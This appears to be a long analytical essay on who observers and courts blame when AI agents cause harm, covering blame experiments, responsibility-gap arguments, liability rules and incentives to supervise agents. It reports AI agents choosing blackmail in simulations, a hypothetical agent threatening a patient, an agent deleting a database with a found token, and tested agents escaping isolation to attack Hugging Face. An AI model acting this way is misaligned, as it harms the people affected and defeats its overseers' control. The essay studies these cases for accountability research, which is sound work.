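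But arithmetic can't explain every trade-off. Brown's blame fell in both of Carro and Lagnado's later studies, even though participants rated each party separately. Meier and colleagues also found a trade-off, in three studies with 628 people in total. In their stories about driving, medicine and the military, a human and a machine acted independently and both contributed to a harm. In the first two studies, participants blamed a party that broke a norm more than one that followed it, whether that party was the human or the machine. In the third, the more they blamed one party, the less they blamed the other, again regardless of which was the machine.

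The relationship between the parties may explain why blaming one more sometimes means blaming the other less, and sometimes doesn't. In Meier and colleagues' work, humans and machines acted side by side, like two drivers in a collision. If one driver ran a red light, that explains the crash and gives observers less reason to suspect the other. A developer's relationship to an AI is different because the AI's bad behavior may be evidence of bad development. Learning that an agent chose to blackmail someone could make observers blame both the agent and the company that released it.

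The bank story fits this explanation. The AI received 19 more points of blame when it chose the crime than when Brown ordered it, but the developer's blame did not fall. The self-driving car received about as much blame as a human driver, while the company behind it received nearly twice as much as the human driver's company. Both comparisons changed more than how much people blamed the AI, so they can't rule out a smaller trade-off, but they show that observers can blame a machine and its makers heavily at the same time. In Carro and Lagnado's version where Brown asked only for money, the average blame scores for the user, the AI and the developer add up to 187, compared with 123 for the user and the AI in the second study.

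### A threat nobody asked for

Suppose the manager of a dental practice uses an AI agent to collect unpaid bills. One company developed the agent's language model, and another sells the bill-collection service. The agent reads in a patient's file that drug use damaged his teeth, and writes to him: "Pay by Friday or I will tell your employer." The manager had asked the agent only to collect the bills, and neither company wanted it to threaten anyone.

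The bank story suggests that observers would blame the developer most if it had failed to test for threats or had ignored what its tests found. Since Anthropic published its blackmail simulations in 2025, a developer would also struggle to claim that such behavior was unforeseeable. But none of these experiments included a developer that had tested carefully. Under the path model, such a developer should receive less blame, because it would have done much of what observers expect. If observers instead blame developers heavily whatever they do, firms could change how much they invest in prevention.

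The deployer might receive almost as much blame as the developer. It let the agent read medical files and send letters without anyone's approval, and observers could fault both decisions even if the model was well made. Participants in the taxi study blamed the company that ran the self-driving car about as much as its manufacturer. The patient may also know only of the bill-collection company, especially if its name is at the top of the letter. But none of the studies distinguished a deployer that configured an agent badly from one that used it exactly as the developer recommended.

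The manager would probably receive the least blame of the three at first. She made an ordinary request, as Brown did when he asked for money. Participants gave him only 36.4 points, even though he had left the AI unsupervised. But she has a duty to protect her patients' records, which makes her more like the nurse. The hospital results suggest that observers would treat her much the same whether she had to approve each letter or could only stop one. She would have a better excuse if the service gave her no way to see or stop the letters, and observers would then have more reason to blame the companies.

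The results also depend on whether observers rate each party separately or divide the blame among them. The scores for the negligent developer, the AI and the user in the bank story convert to shares of about 44%, 37% and 19%. Adding a deployer with the taxi company's score of 68.4 would reduce these shares to about 32%, 27% and 14% and give the deployer about 27%. This calculation combines two different studies, so it is only an illustration. A developer's share can therefore shrink because another company is involved, even if nobody blames the developer any less. This matters to mock jurors and courts that have to apportion fault.

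A threat also differs from a theft or a crash because the people behind the agent often have time to stop it. If the patient calls the practice on Wednesday to complain, the manager can withdraw the letter before the agent contacts his employer. If she does nothing, or accepts his payment knowing why he made it, observers have reason to blame her for a deliberate choice as well as an oversight. MJ Rathbun's operator, who kept the agent running after the attack, can be criticized for the same reason.

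## Who bears the fault when the AI cannot be held liable

Observers can blame an AI agent, but they can't hold it liable, because an AI system is not a legal person in American law. The patient whom the dental agent threatened could sue only the manager and the two companies. If all three had been careful, he might have nobody to blame either. Philosophers were discussing this possibility long before AI agents could send emails.

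### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias raised the problem in 2004 for machines that learn, and Robert Sparrow applied it to autonomous weapons. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, put their reasoning in a general form, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can justly hold a self-learning, autonomous system morally responsible for what it does.
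2. In some situations, nobody can justly hold a human (the programmer, user or owner) morally responsible for what the system does.
3. So some harmful acts by these systems leave nobody whom it would be just to hold responsible.

Sparrow imagines an aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Its targeting works perfectly, and it has reasons for the attack, though not ones that justify it. A human pilot would be charged with a war crime. Sparrow argues that the aircraft can't be responsible, because responsibility requires the possibility of punishment and a machine can't suffer. He thinks blaming the programmer or the commanding officer would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving their care.

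The claim that no human is responsible relies on the control principle, which holds that people are to blame only for what they sufficiently control. A driver who has her car checked regularly is not to blame if a wheel comes off without warning. Matthias argues that people similarly lack control over machines whose behavior changes as they learn.

Critics mostly attack this claim. Sven Nyholm argues that people who supervise an AI must sometimes answer for what it does, as supervisors do for their subordinates. A developer also decides whether to release an agent it can't predict. The argument for a responsibility gap is more convincing if the developer tested the agent for threats, the deployer limited what it could read and send, the operator was watching, and the agent still threatened someone in a way none of them could reasonably have expected.

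### The desire to punish somebody

In 2016 John Danaher added a claim about psychology to the argument. In Kneer and Christen's slightly adapted version, it comes to this:

1. Some harmful acts by autonomous systems leave nobody whom it would be just to hold responsible.
2. When an agent causes harm, people want to hold somebody morally responsible and punish them.
3. So people will sometimes want to punish somebody when there is nobody they can justly punish.

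Danaher describes a retribution gap, in which people want to punish someone for harm a robot caused but no one deserves the punishment. He worries that people will blame a programmer or owner who took every precaution. Manufacturers and users could also protect themselves by directing blame at the robot, since people readily blame machines. If the desire to punish often went unsatisfied, people might lose trust in the rule of law.

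Kneer and Christen tested whether people behave as these arguments assume, using a story based on Sparrow's. A general sends an aircraft to bomb an enemy factory, and the pilot instead bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. The pilot is either an experienced human called Woods or an AI called EMEX2, "fully capable of taking its own decisions". The final sample had 307 participants from the United States (103), Japan (87) and Germany (117). They rated how wrong the bombing was and how responsible the pilot and the general were on seven-point scales. Kneer and Christen asked about causal responsibility separately so that participants would not confuse it with moral responsibility.

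Participants considered the bombing about equally wrong whether an AI or a human pilot carried it out. They held the AI less morally responsible than the pilot, with a medium difference in the United States (d = 0.62) and larger ones in Japan (0.80) and Germany (1.22). But the AI's average responsibility rating was above the midpoint of the scale overall. Sparrow had expected people to resist the idea of a morally responsible machine, but these participants mostly did not.

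Participants also held the general more responsible when he had sent the AI than when he had sent a human pilot, by similar amounts in all three countries (d = 0.58 to 0.73). The average of the pilot's and general's ratings did not differ significantly between the human and AI versions. People seem to have assigned about the same total responsibility in both cases, but shifted some of it from the pilot to the general when the pilot was an AI.

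Participants in Kneer and Christen's study held the general more responsible when he sent the AI than when he sent Woods. This conflicts with the paper's statement, at one point, that people partly excuse commanders who work with a machine. The general who sent the AI was judged less responsible only in comparison with Woods himself.

The experiment supports Danaher's claim that people look for someone to hold responsible, but it didn't measure whether participants wanted to punish anyone. It also can't show that they blamed an innocent general. The story does not describe any precautions he took, so participants may have thought it reckless to give an AI full control of a bomber. In that case, like Nyholm, they would have rejected the idea that no human was at fault.

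### Who takes the AI's share

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the human operator nearest to an automated system, who takes too much of the responsibility when it fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator similarly absorbs blame, but this protects the system and the company behind it.

Nguyen and colleagues looked for a related effect they call blame leakage, in which people first blame an AI system, learn that it can't be legally at fault, and then shift its share of the blame to the victim or the user instead of the deployer. In November 2026, 199 American participants acted as jurors in their study. All had at least a bachelor's degree, making them more educated than most juries. They learned to count an action as fault only if a careful person would not have done it, the harm would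 probably not have happened without it, and that kind of harm was foreseeable.

Each participant judged two of four stories. In every one, the victim lost $100,000 and none of the parties on trial had intended any harm:

- **Fake kidnapping:** A fan used an AI tool and other software to make recordings of an influencer crying that she had been kidnapped. A scammer played one to her husband, who sent him money without calling her.
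- **Weight-loss plan:** A man with a kidney condition followed an AI diet plan that a friend had passed on, along with the friend's own advice to fast. He ignored the AI's warning to see a doctor, and the fasting damaged his kidneys.
- **Leaked manuscript:** An editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later gave long excerpts to other users. The author lost his book deal.
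- **Data loss:** A restaurant owner asked an AI system to speed up his website. It deleted files belonging to a shop that shared the server, whose owner had ignored advice to make backups.

In the experiment, participants first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. They then learned that the AI was not a legal person and divided the fault again among the other three. Finally, they learned how their percentages would affect the money each party paid or received and divided the fault once more.

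In the first phase, 36% of participants gave the AI some fault in at least one story. They did so in 97 of the 389 judgments analyzed, each being one participant's view of one story. Participants faulted the AI most often in the stories about the manuscript (39.6% of judgments) and the deleted data (37.1%), in which it had helped cause the harm. One participant gave it 65% of the fault for deleting the data "without checking with anyone first". Participants who saw more of a mind in the AI systems they used every day were not reliably more likely to blame the one in the story.

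Three participants first divided the fault for the leaked manuscript the same way, then reassigned the AI's 15% differently. The table shows their answers and the two allocations that Nguyen and colleagues used for comparison.

| Allocation | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three participants, phase one | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Absolute reference | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
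| Proportional reference | 11.8% | 47.1% | 41.2% | – |
| Participant A, phase two | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Participant B, phase two | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Participant C, phase two | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

In the absolute reference, the deployer takes the AI's whole share. In the proportional reference, every other share grows by the same factor, so the victim's 10% becomes 10 ÷ 0.85, or 11.8%. Participant A matched the absolute reference, so none of the AI's share moved to the victim or user. Participant B wrote that "the people and company involved should share that responsibility", and gave the victim and user together 8 points more than the absolute reference does, but no more than the proportional reference does, apart from rounding. Participant C gave the victim and user more fault than either reference does, and gave the deployer less than before the AI was removed.

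By the absolute measure, blame shifted from the AI to the victim, the user or both in 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI (73%). It shifted only to the victim in 23, only to the user in 31, and to both in 17. By the proportional measure, it shifted in 26 of 95 judgments (27%). This measure excludes two judgments in which the AI had received all the fault. Nguyen and colleagues ignored changes of up to one point or a tenth of the AI's share, whichever was larger.

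The lower figure is better evidence that people single out victims and users for extra blame, because Participant B counts toward the 73% despite keeping the other parties' shares in the same proportions. The absolute measure is useful for estimating how often jurors depart from a rule that makes deployers answer for their AI systems. Even the 27% may include some people who changed their minds for other reasons. Participants could see their earlier answers, so they hadn't forgotten them, but no comparison group divided the fault twice without learning anything new about the AI. Leakage is also not always a mistake. In the weight-loss story, the AI's plan was safe, so participants had little reason to give its share to the company behind it.

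Participant C's answer would reduce the author's compensation. In many American states, a court deducts the victim's share of fault from the compensation. If each defendant then pays only its own share and the editor has no money, the author collects $30,000 from the deployer, compared with $55,000 if the deployer had taken the AI's share. Under joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect everything he is owed from any defendant at fault, he could collect $75,000 from the deployer instead of $90,000. He would lose that $15,000 because some of the AI's blame shifted to him, but the blame that shifted to the editor would not reduce what he could collect.

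The third phase tested whether jurors would change their findings to get around such rules. A third of the participants, the control group, learned rules under which payments rise and fall steadily with fault. The others each learned one rule with a sharp cutoff, such as one that gives nothing to a victim who is at least 50% at fault. Only 10 of 258 judgments under the cutoff rules crossed the cutoff (3.9%), compared with 3 of 131 in the control group (2.3%). One participant lowered a victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to restore the compensation, and gave the same reasons as before. Participants who crossed a cutoff and gave reasons cited the facts of the case and never mentioned the money.

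### If the agent meant to threaten someone

All four stories involved accidental harm. The kidnapping scam resembles a ransom demand, but the scammer was not on trial, and the user and deployer knew nothing about his plan. Applying the results to a threat therefore requires some guesswork.

Jurors would probably give a larger initial share of the fault to an AI that makes a threat than to one that deletes the wrong files, because the threat looks more intentional and the path model predicts more blame for intentional acts. That leaves more fault to reassign later. Suppose a juror gives the dental agent 40%, the company that sells the bill-collection service 35%, the manager 25% and the patient nothing. If the company takes the agent's whole share, its fault rises to 75%. If the juror instead scales up the remaining shares in proportion, the company gets 58% and the manager 42%. The manager's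 share grows by 17 points, although the juror thinks no worse of her.

The patient's share stays at zero in both cases because it was zero before the shares were scaled up. Unlike many of the victims in the experiment, someone who receives a blackmail letter usually hasn't been careless. He could receive some of the blame only if jurors started to see him differently, perhaps because he hadn't paid his bill.

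The hospital clerk who sends a patient's file to a blackmailing agent is in a worse position. She is one of the people who helped cause the harm, and she was the last human to act. If the patient sues, jurors who can't blame the agent might well assign her part of its share of the blame. That would make her a moral crumple zone, taking blame for a system she neither operated nor chose. Whether they do should depend on how far they accept the threat as an excuse.

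Intention also creates a legal problem that accidents don't, because some laws require a person to have intended the act. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* describes a Senate hearing on September 30, 2026, as partly about how liability could reach developers. At that hearing, the law professor Paul Ohm testified that hacking laws fit AI agents badly. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Ohm pointed out that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires a person to access a computer intentionally. An extortion law that requires a person to intend the threat would have the same problem. Prosecutors can charge an operator who ordered the threat, but they may have no one to charge if the agent came up with it alone, however deliberate the message looks to the person who receives it.

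### The rules in December 2026

Ordinary people tend to divide fault among everyone involved, sometimes including the machine. None of the main current or proposed rules assigns fault to the machine, but some come closer than others to how people divide it among everyone else.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products released after December 9, 2026, and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Nguyen and colleagues describe its liability as strict, which means that victims need not prove negligence, although they must still show that the product was defective. If two or more businesses are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover the full amount from any of them. A careful developer could therefore have to pay for a harm that few observers would blame it for. The directive covers personal injury, including medically recognized psychological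 harm, and damage to property and private data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or invasions of privacy on their own, so a patient who paid the dental agent and suffered only embarrassment might get nothing.

Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is closer to public judgment. Courts will divide fault between developers and deployers according to how responsible each was, much as study participants divide blame, except that courts can't assign any to the AI. The provision applies only to discrimination cases over important decisions that an automated system materially influenced, so it wouldn't help someone an agent had threatened unless the case also involved such a decision.

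Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, rejects the idea that an agent could take the blame for a company. At a Reuters event on September 25, 2026, he said that when a tool does what someone told it to, nobody asks what to do about the tool. Zweifel-Keegan reports that he also criticized companies for describing agents in human terms to avoid liability. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, says he refuses to treat agents as "independent actors".

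For an obedient agent, this matches the public's tendency to blame the user. But it overrides their tendency to blame an AI more than its user when the AI chose the crime, as in the bank story. His comparison with a tool is also less convincing there, since nobody told the agent to make a threat. A better argument is that somebody gave it the access it needed and failed to set limits. Ferguson seems to have this in mind when he says "audit trails tell the real story", because a log can record who authorized a task and what the agent had permission to do.

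Ferguson's remarks are not a new rule, and the FTC's powers have limits. As a commissioner, he had opposed a settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews, arguing that the FTC must prove substantial injury that consumers could not avoid. The agency set aside the settlement order in December 2025. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reads this as a sign that the FTC won't broadly restrict AI tools merely because someone could misuse them. The FTC would have a stronger case if an agent had actually threatened customers. In September 2026 it reportedly opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR, partly over agents that had operated outside their test environments.

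Congress is considering rules that would put more of the liability on developers. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make them liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The dental agent's letter would seem to qualify, because the developer didn't intend it and the patient was an outsider. The blackmail in the 2025 simulation might not, since its target worked for the company using the agent. The draft matches the public's tendency to blame developers heavily, but not its tendency to give part of the fault to the AI. How far it otherwise departs from public judgment would depend on whether developers could avoid liability by proving they had been careful. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, describes a separate draft, Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, which would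 make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

None of this is federal law yet. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, but experts warn that existing law may not cover agents that act on their own. In *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, Stan (2026) found no clear answer for break-ins that no human had ordered. Legal scholars quoted in The Star's *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?* (2026) also expect difficulties, but think a company would clearly be responsible if its executives understood the predicted risks. Ordinary observers may care less about such knowledge, which made little difference to how much they blamed the developer in the bank story.

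### Public judgment or prevention

Lawmakers could try to make liability match public judgment. The main argument for this is legitimacy. If courts regularly let off people whom the public considers guilty, or make blameless companies pay, people may lose trust in the law, as Danaher fears. American courts also rely on jurors to decide who was at fault, and jurors apply their ordinary sense of fairness. A fault-based rule also protects careful developers. Strict liability could make them pay for a threat they had done everything reasonable to prevent, which seems unfair to anyone who accepts the control principle.

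Public judgment is hard to turn into liability rules because it changes with how people are asked, including how many parties they must divide the blame among. It may also depend on how a company describes its product. Danaher's worry about manipulation and Ferguson's complaint about describing AI in human terms are much the same. If liability followed first impressions, a company that calls its agent "rogue" might pay less. The public also assigns part of the blame to the AI, which has no money to pay damages.

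The alternative is to place liability where someone can prevent the harm. In Brinsa's example, a coding agent at a small company called PocketOS found a password-like token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the company's main database. Whether the agent "decided" to do this matters little for prevention, because people chose where to keep the token and how much it could unlock. The bill-collection company could also have kept its agent out of patients' medical files. Making such a company pay gives it a reason to take precautions.

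Arguments about fairness and cost also support holding companies liable for their AI agents. Companies already answer for their employees under vicarious liability, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that a company would have a reason to replace employees with AI if it did not have to answer for an agent. In a 1944 case about a Coca-Cola bottle, Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court argued that a manufacturer can insure itself against injuries and spread the cost among its customers, while the injured person often can't.

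Sometimes more than one company could have prevented the harm. The developer can train a model not to make threats, the deployer can limit its access, and the operator can stop it. Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. Victims would not have to work out who could have prevented the harm most easily, and companies could divide the liability among themselves by contract. Nevada and Oregon already make similar exceptions to their usual liability rules for some kinds of pollution. Small companies might have to pay a bankrupt user's share, however, and Nguyen and colleagues accept that the proposal may slow innovation.

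The two approaches conflict less than they appear to, because someone can be liable without being to blame, like the food plant manager in Alicke's example. Strict liability compensates the victim even if nobody deserves blame, so it doesn't require anyone to show that the responsibility gap is an illusion. The case for requiring real fault is much stronger for criminal punishment, because punishment expresses blame. Compensation may not satisfy people who want somebody punished, so this approach would leave Danaher's retribution gap open, but punishing a careful developer to close it would be worse.

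On the present evidence, prevention is a better guide than jurors' judgments to who should pay, but those judgments still help show who was careless. One way to combine the two is to have jurors assign fault to the AI and then add its share to the deployer's. American courts already do this with employees. In the Pennsylvania case *Spencer v. Johnson*, the jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two, and the total of 64% put the employer above the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability. For the leaked manuscript, this method would have given the deployer 55% in all three participants' cases and left no share with the AI, which cannot be held liable. However, jurors might assign the AI a smaller share if they knew the deployer would pay for it, and the mock-juror experiment did not test this.

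## What expected blame does to the incentive to supervise

Blame can make people careful before anything goes wrong, because they want to avoid it. But if they expect observers to blame the AI, they may take less care. The worry comes down to this argument:

1. People who run AI agents foresee how observers will assign blame if an agent does harm.
2. They act partly to avoid blame.
3. Blame that lands on the AI costs them little.
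4. So they supervise their agents less than they would if all the blame fell on them.

Suppose the manager of the dental practice could lower the yearly chance of a threat from 10% to 4% by reading the agent's letters before it sends them. If a threat would cost her $100,000 in legal fees and lost patients, reading the letters would save her an expected $6,000 a year. If observers put half the blame on the agent and her loss falls to $50,000, reading them would save her only $3,000. If the time this took her was worth $4,000, she would then have no selfish reason to do it, although her patients would be in just as much danger.

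The example assumes that observers would blame her equally whether or not she had read the letters. If they would blame her much more for not reading them, supervising could still be worth her while, even if all three premises are true.

### Whether people foresee the blame

*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) tested whether people can escape punishment by delegating to a machine. At a German university, 149 participants each tried to solve ten logic puzzles, then chose whether to use their own answers or a delegate's. The delegate was another participant for 76 of them and, for the other 73, an algorithm that made as many mistakes as the people in the room. One randomly chosen answer decided whether a third person received extra money.

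Participants also judged the person whose choice had affected their own pay. For each possible choice and outcome, they could raise or lower that person's pay by up to 40 units (€4). The table shows the average change.

| Group | Whose answers counted | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human delegate available | Own | +20.28 | +7.29 |
| Human delegate available | Delegate's | +20.94 | +8.26 |
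| Machine delegate available | Own | +23.78 | +8.53 |
| Machine delegate available | Delegate's | +27.00 | +12.96 |

On average, participants gave rewards even after failures, so "punishment" here mostly means a smaller reward. After a failure, people who had used the machine received 4.43 units more than people in the same group who had relied on themselves (p = .041). Using a human delegate made no reliable difference.

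Feier and colleagues conclude that machines can help people avoid punishment, but they do not report testing whether a machine helped more than a human delegate did. A rough calculation from their p-values suggests that the difference would not be significant (p ≈ .2). Using the machine also brought slightly larger rewards after a success, though not reliably, so participants may simply have approved of using it.

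The participants also didn't seem to foresee the leniency. If they had, more of them should have delegated to a machine than to a human. The shares were 56% and 46%, but the difference was not significant. The sample was small, and the data are compatible with a gap of up to about 26 points. People delegated more if they thought they had made many mistakes themselves, which suggests they cared about the third person's money. Even if the participants didn't foresee the leniency, a company that runs agents for years can learn how the public reacts, and Feier and colleagues warn that others may exploit the leniency once people know about it.

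An operator who wrongly expects others to blame the AI still has as much reason to relax as one who is right. *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias* (Dong and Bocian, 2023) gives some reason to expect this mistake. In the paper's first study, 391 Americans imagined that either they or someone called Alex had set a self-driving car to an "Assertive" mode, and that it had hit a pedestrian. On a scale where −50 was the harshest judgment, they gave themselves −32.6 and Alex −36.0. They also credited the car with slightly more agency when they were the owner (3.9 versus 3.5 out of 7).

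In the second study, about half of the 587 participants judged a decision to keep $8 of $10 and give a stranger $2. Either the participant or someone else had made the decision after consulting an AI adviser called Delphi. When Delphi had called the split ethical, participants judged themselves more leniently (−11.6) than someone else (−20.8). When it had called the split unethical, they were harsher on themselves (−18.2) than on someone else (−12.9). A third study, with 281 people, tested for similar favoritism toward people of the participant's own gender. The averages show it only when Delphi had approved the choice, but the paper's significance tests don't match the averages, so the result is hard to interpret.

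Dong and Bocian conclude that people hold AI responsible for their own transgressions but not for others'. This goes beyond their data, because they didn't ask participants how responsible the AI was. They used the car's agency as a stand-in for responsibility, and participants attributed nearly as much agency to the car when Alex owned it. They also didn't include a human adviser, who might have served equally well as an excuse. The studies do suggest that an operator may be more lenient with herself than observers will be, and so underestimate the blame she faces.

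### Whether people act to avoid it

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied how people behave when a machine can do something dishonest for them. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned from 1 cent for each one reported to 6 cents for each six. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others delegated the reporting to a simple program. The researchers ran the experiment twice, with 597 and 801 people, and got nearly the same results.

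| How participants reported | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Participants cheated most when they didn't have to say how the machine should cheat. The 15% figure partly reflects a strict definition, which counted anyone who moved the dial even one notch from full accuracy as at least partly dishonest. But the main findings held when the researchers looked at the size of the reported numbers instead.

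Being able to give the delegate a vague goal mattered more than whether the delegate was a machine. When 390 other participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, with no reliable difference between human and machine delegates. In a similar experiment about taxes, participants asked machines to declare slightly less of their income than they asked humans to (82.9% versus 85.0%).

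Human delegates carried out about 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating, while four language models carried out about 60% to 95%. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, and newer models may refuse more often. Still, an operator who replaces an employee with an agent may lose someone who would have refused a bad order, which makes supervision more important.

Nobody judged the people who gave the instructions, so they may have been protecting their self-image rather than avoiding blame from others. Köbis and colleagues also studied instructions, not supervision. But an operator can stay ignorant either by giving vague instructions or by not checking what the agent does. The manager who types "get the bills paid" and never reads the letters can say she didn't know about the threat, and MJ Rathbun's operator told the agent "you respond, dont ask me".

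Studies of delegation between humans provide better evidence about blame itself. According to Feier and colleagues' review, Fischbacher and his coauthors found that shifting blame was a powerful motive for delegating. But delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that delegating made people more cooperative in a game about a shared danger.

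### Whether blaming the AI is cheap

Blaming an agent has almost no consequences for an anonymous operator. Scott Shambaugh's readers could criticize MJ Rathbun's operator, but they didn't know whom to complain about or sue.

A well-known company has more to lose when its AI agent coerces someone, because customers can blame the agent and still avoid the company's products. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, a review of research on trust, describes a study in which people were less inclined to blame an organization for discrimination by an algorithm than by a human, but still thought less of the organization. In service jobs, people held a robot less responsible for a mistake than a human worker, and they held the company more responsible when the robot made the mistake.

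Companies often also receive a lot of blame, as the negligent developer did in the bank story. Carro and Lagnado found that people blamed developers about as much for skipping tests as for ignoring test results, so a developer can't count on avoiding blame by not testing. Joo found that people blamed a company less when they saw a mind in its AI, but only when they had to divide a fixed total of blame.

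Regulatory investigations can also take up a company's time and money, even if nobody is ever penalized. The FTC, for example, plans to seek testimony from executives in its investigation of AI developers, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*. The claim that operators lose little by blaming the AI is therefore most convincing for operators whom nobody can identify and least convincing for large developers.

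### The supervisor as a shield

Supervising an agent can also attract blame. Suppose the manager would lose $40,000 if she left the dental agent alone and it sent a threat, because observers would mostly blame the agent. If she read the letters and missed the threat, they would blame her and she would lose $100,000. If reading the letters reduced the chance of a threat being sent from 10% to 4%, her expected loss would be $4,000 either way, so reading them would save her nothing even if it took no time.

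Observers seem to blame people who had only a theoretical chance to intervene. Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues found in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* that people blamed a human more for an AI's mistake if the human could have taken control. ACSH's *The Illusion of Control* describes one of the experiments, in which 454 Americans read about a fully autonomous car that injured a child. If the car had an override, participants saw the human as more of a cause of the injury and thought more about what the human could have done differently. Both judgments were associated with greater blame. Arnestad and colleagues also note that people want a manual mode, so they either don't foresee the extra blame or value control enough to accept it.

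A company could take advantage of this by appointing a supervisor who can do very little, creating a moral crumple zone on purpose. In the hospital experiment described earlier, participants held the nurse about as responsible when she could merely intervene as when she approved every decision. Removing her control entirely also changed the ratings of the hospital's board, presumably by raising them. If so, giving the nurse nominal control protected the board.

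Supervisors may judge responsibility differently. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people watch videos from a delivery drone and choose how to deal with emergencies. A simulated AI offered them six, four, two or one of the possible actions, though they could also reject them all. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever they did. People offered one action felt less responsible than everyone else, while those offered two felt about as responsible as those offered six. The number of options didn't reliably change how responsible people held the AI's developer.

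People with a single option also made the best decisions, because the option the AI left them was always the right one. A company could therefore have a good safety reason to restrict its supervisors' options. But Faas and colleagues warn that designers might add "pseudo-choices" that make people feel responsible without giving them real control. Participants rejected every available action in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing couldn't save the drone.

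These results suggest that observers could blame a nominal supervisor who doesn't feel responsible. Someone who understands this might refuse the job, ask for more pay, or insist on the power to stop the agent. No experiment appears to have tested which of these people would do, or whether companies appoint supervisors to take the blame. The car and drone studies also involved accidents rather than coercion. Observers might blame a manager even more if an agent's threat was in her list of drafts, because she could have discovered it just by reading them.

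### The dispute over "rogue"

The words people use for an agent's behavior could also affect who gets blamed. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. According to Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), METR found that 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation found a way to communicate, and 700 of them joined the attack. News stories about this and similar incidents often said the agents had "gone rogue".

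Glyn Moody, who wrote the Techdirt article, calls the phrase an unhelpful anthropomorphism. Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, argues that it lets companies escape responsibility. He discusses other incidents in which OpenAI's agents got into government databases. He says the agents' behavior was unexpected, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have restricted it. In the Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’*, Anika Collier Navaroli compares such agents to a child who figures out how to get onto a hotel's Wi-Fi. She cites the Associated Press's advice that journalists explain who built a system and whom it could affect.

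On the other side, "rogue" correctly implies that nobody ordered the behavior. Higgins's objection also fits the Hugging Face attack poorly, since those agents had got around measures meant to isolate them. In *They can book trips and manage work projects*, the law professor Simon Chesterman (2026) accepts that the law can deal with many of the mistakes agents make, but thinks harder questions arise when delegation becomes loss of control. Observers need some way to mark that difference, because a company that ordered a break-in deserves more blame than one that failed to prevent it. "Unauthorized" would do this without suggesting that the agent was rebellious, although it could still hide how much access the company had given the agent.

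No experiment appears to have tested the word "rogue", but two have tested similar changes of wording. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, told 122 students about a chatbot whose medical advice had put people in the hospital. One version said that the chatbot "made an error", while the other presented it as the company's instrument. In a model that accounted for experience with AI, the students held the company less responsible when the wording made the chatbot the actor. But their average rating of the company's responsibility was slightly higher with that wording (72.1 out of 100, compared with 69.3), so this is weak evidence that wording protects companies.

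Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, found a clearer effect. They described an AI either as a tool that an artist used or as an artist itself. In some versions its picture sold at a prestigious auction, and in others it broke copyright law and led to a fine. When the AI was described as an artist, participants assigned more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm, and less to the human artist who had used the AI. If the word "rogue" works in the same way, it shifts blame from operators to developers, which is not what Higgins fears.

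Researchers could test this by describing the dental agent's threat in three ways: the agent "went rogue", it "sent a threat nobody had ordered", or "the company's software sent a threat". They should also vary whether the company had tried to prevent threats. "Rogue" can imply that the agent broke a restriction, and readers who assume this may excuse a company that never set one.

### What would strengthen the incentive

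Better records would make it harder to leave the blame with the AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that people can't approve every action an agent takes during a long task, and that they start rubber-stamping when they have too much to approve. Reviewing an agent's work afterward requires a log of its actions. The dental agent's log could show that the manager opened a patient's complaint and did nothing, and knowing this in advance would give her a reason to act. But an operator who avoids reading letters can also avoid the logs.

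Outside auditors help with that problem, because they read the logs even if the operator would rather not. They also make it easier to foresee that a company's own choices will come to light. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which gives observers more reason to trust the findings. But METR didn't examine how OpenAI conducted its own investigation, so it left out some of the company's decisions.

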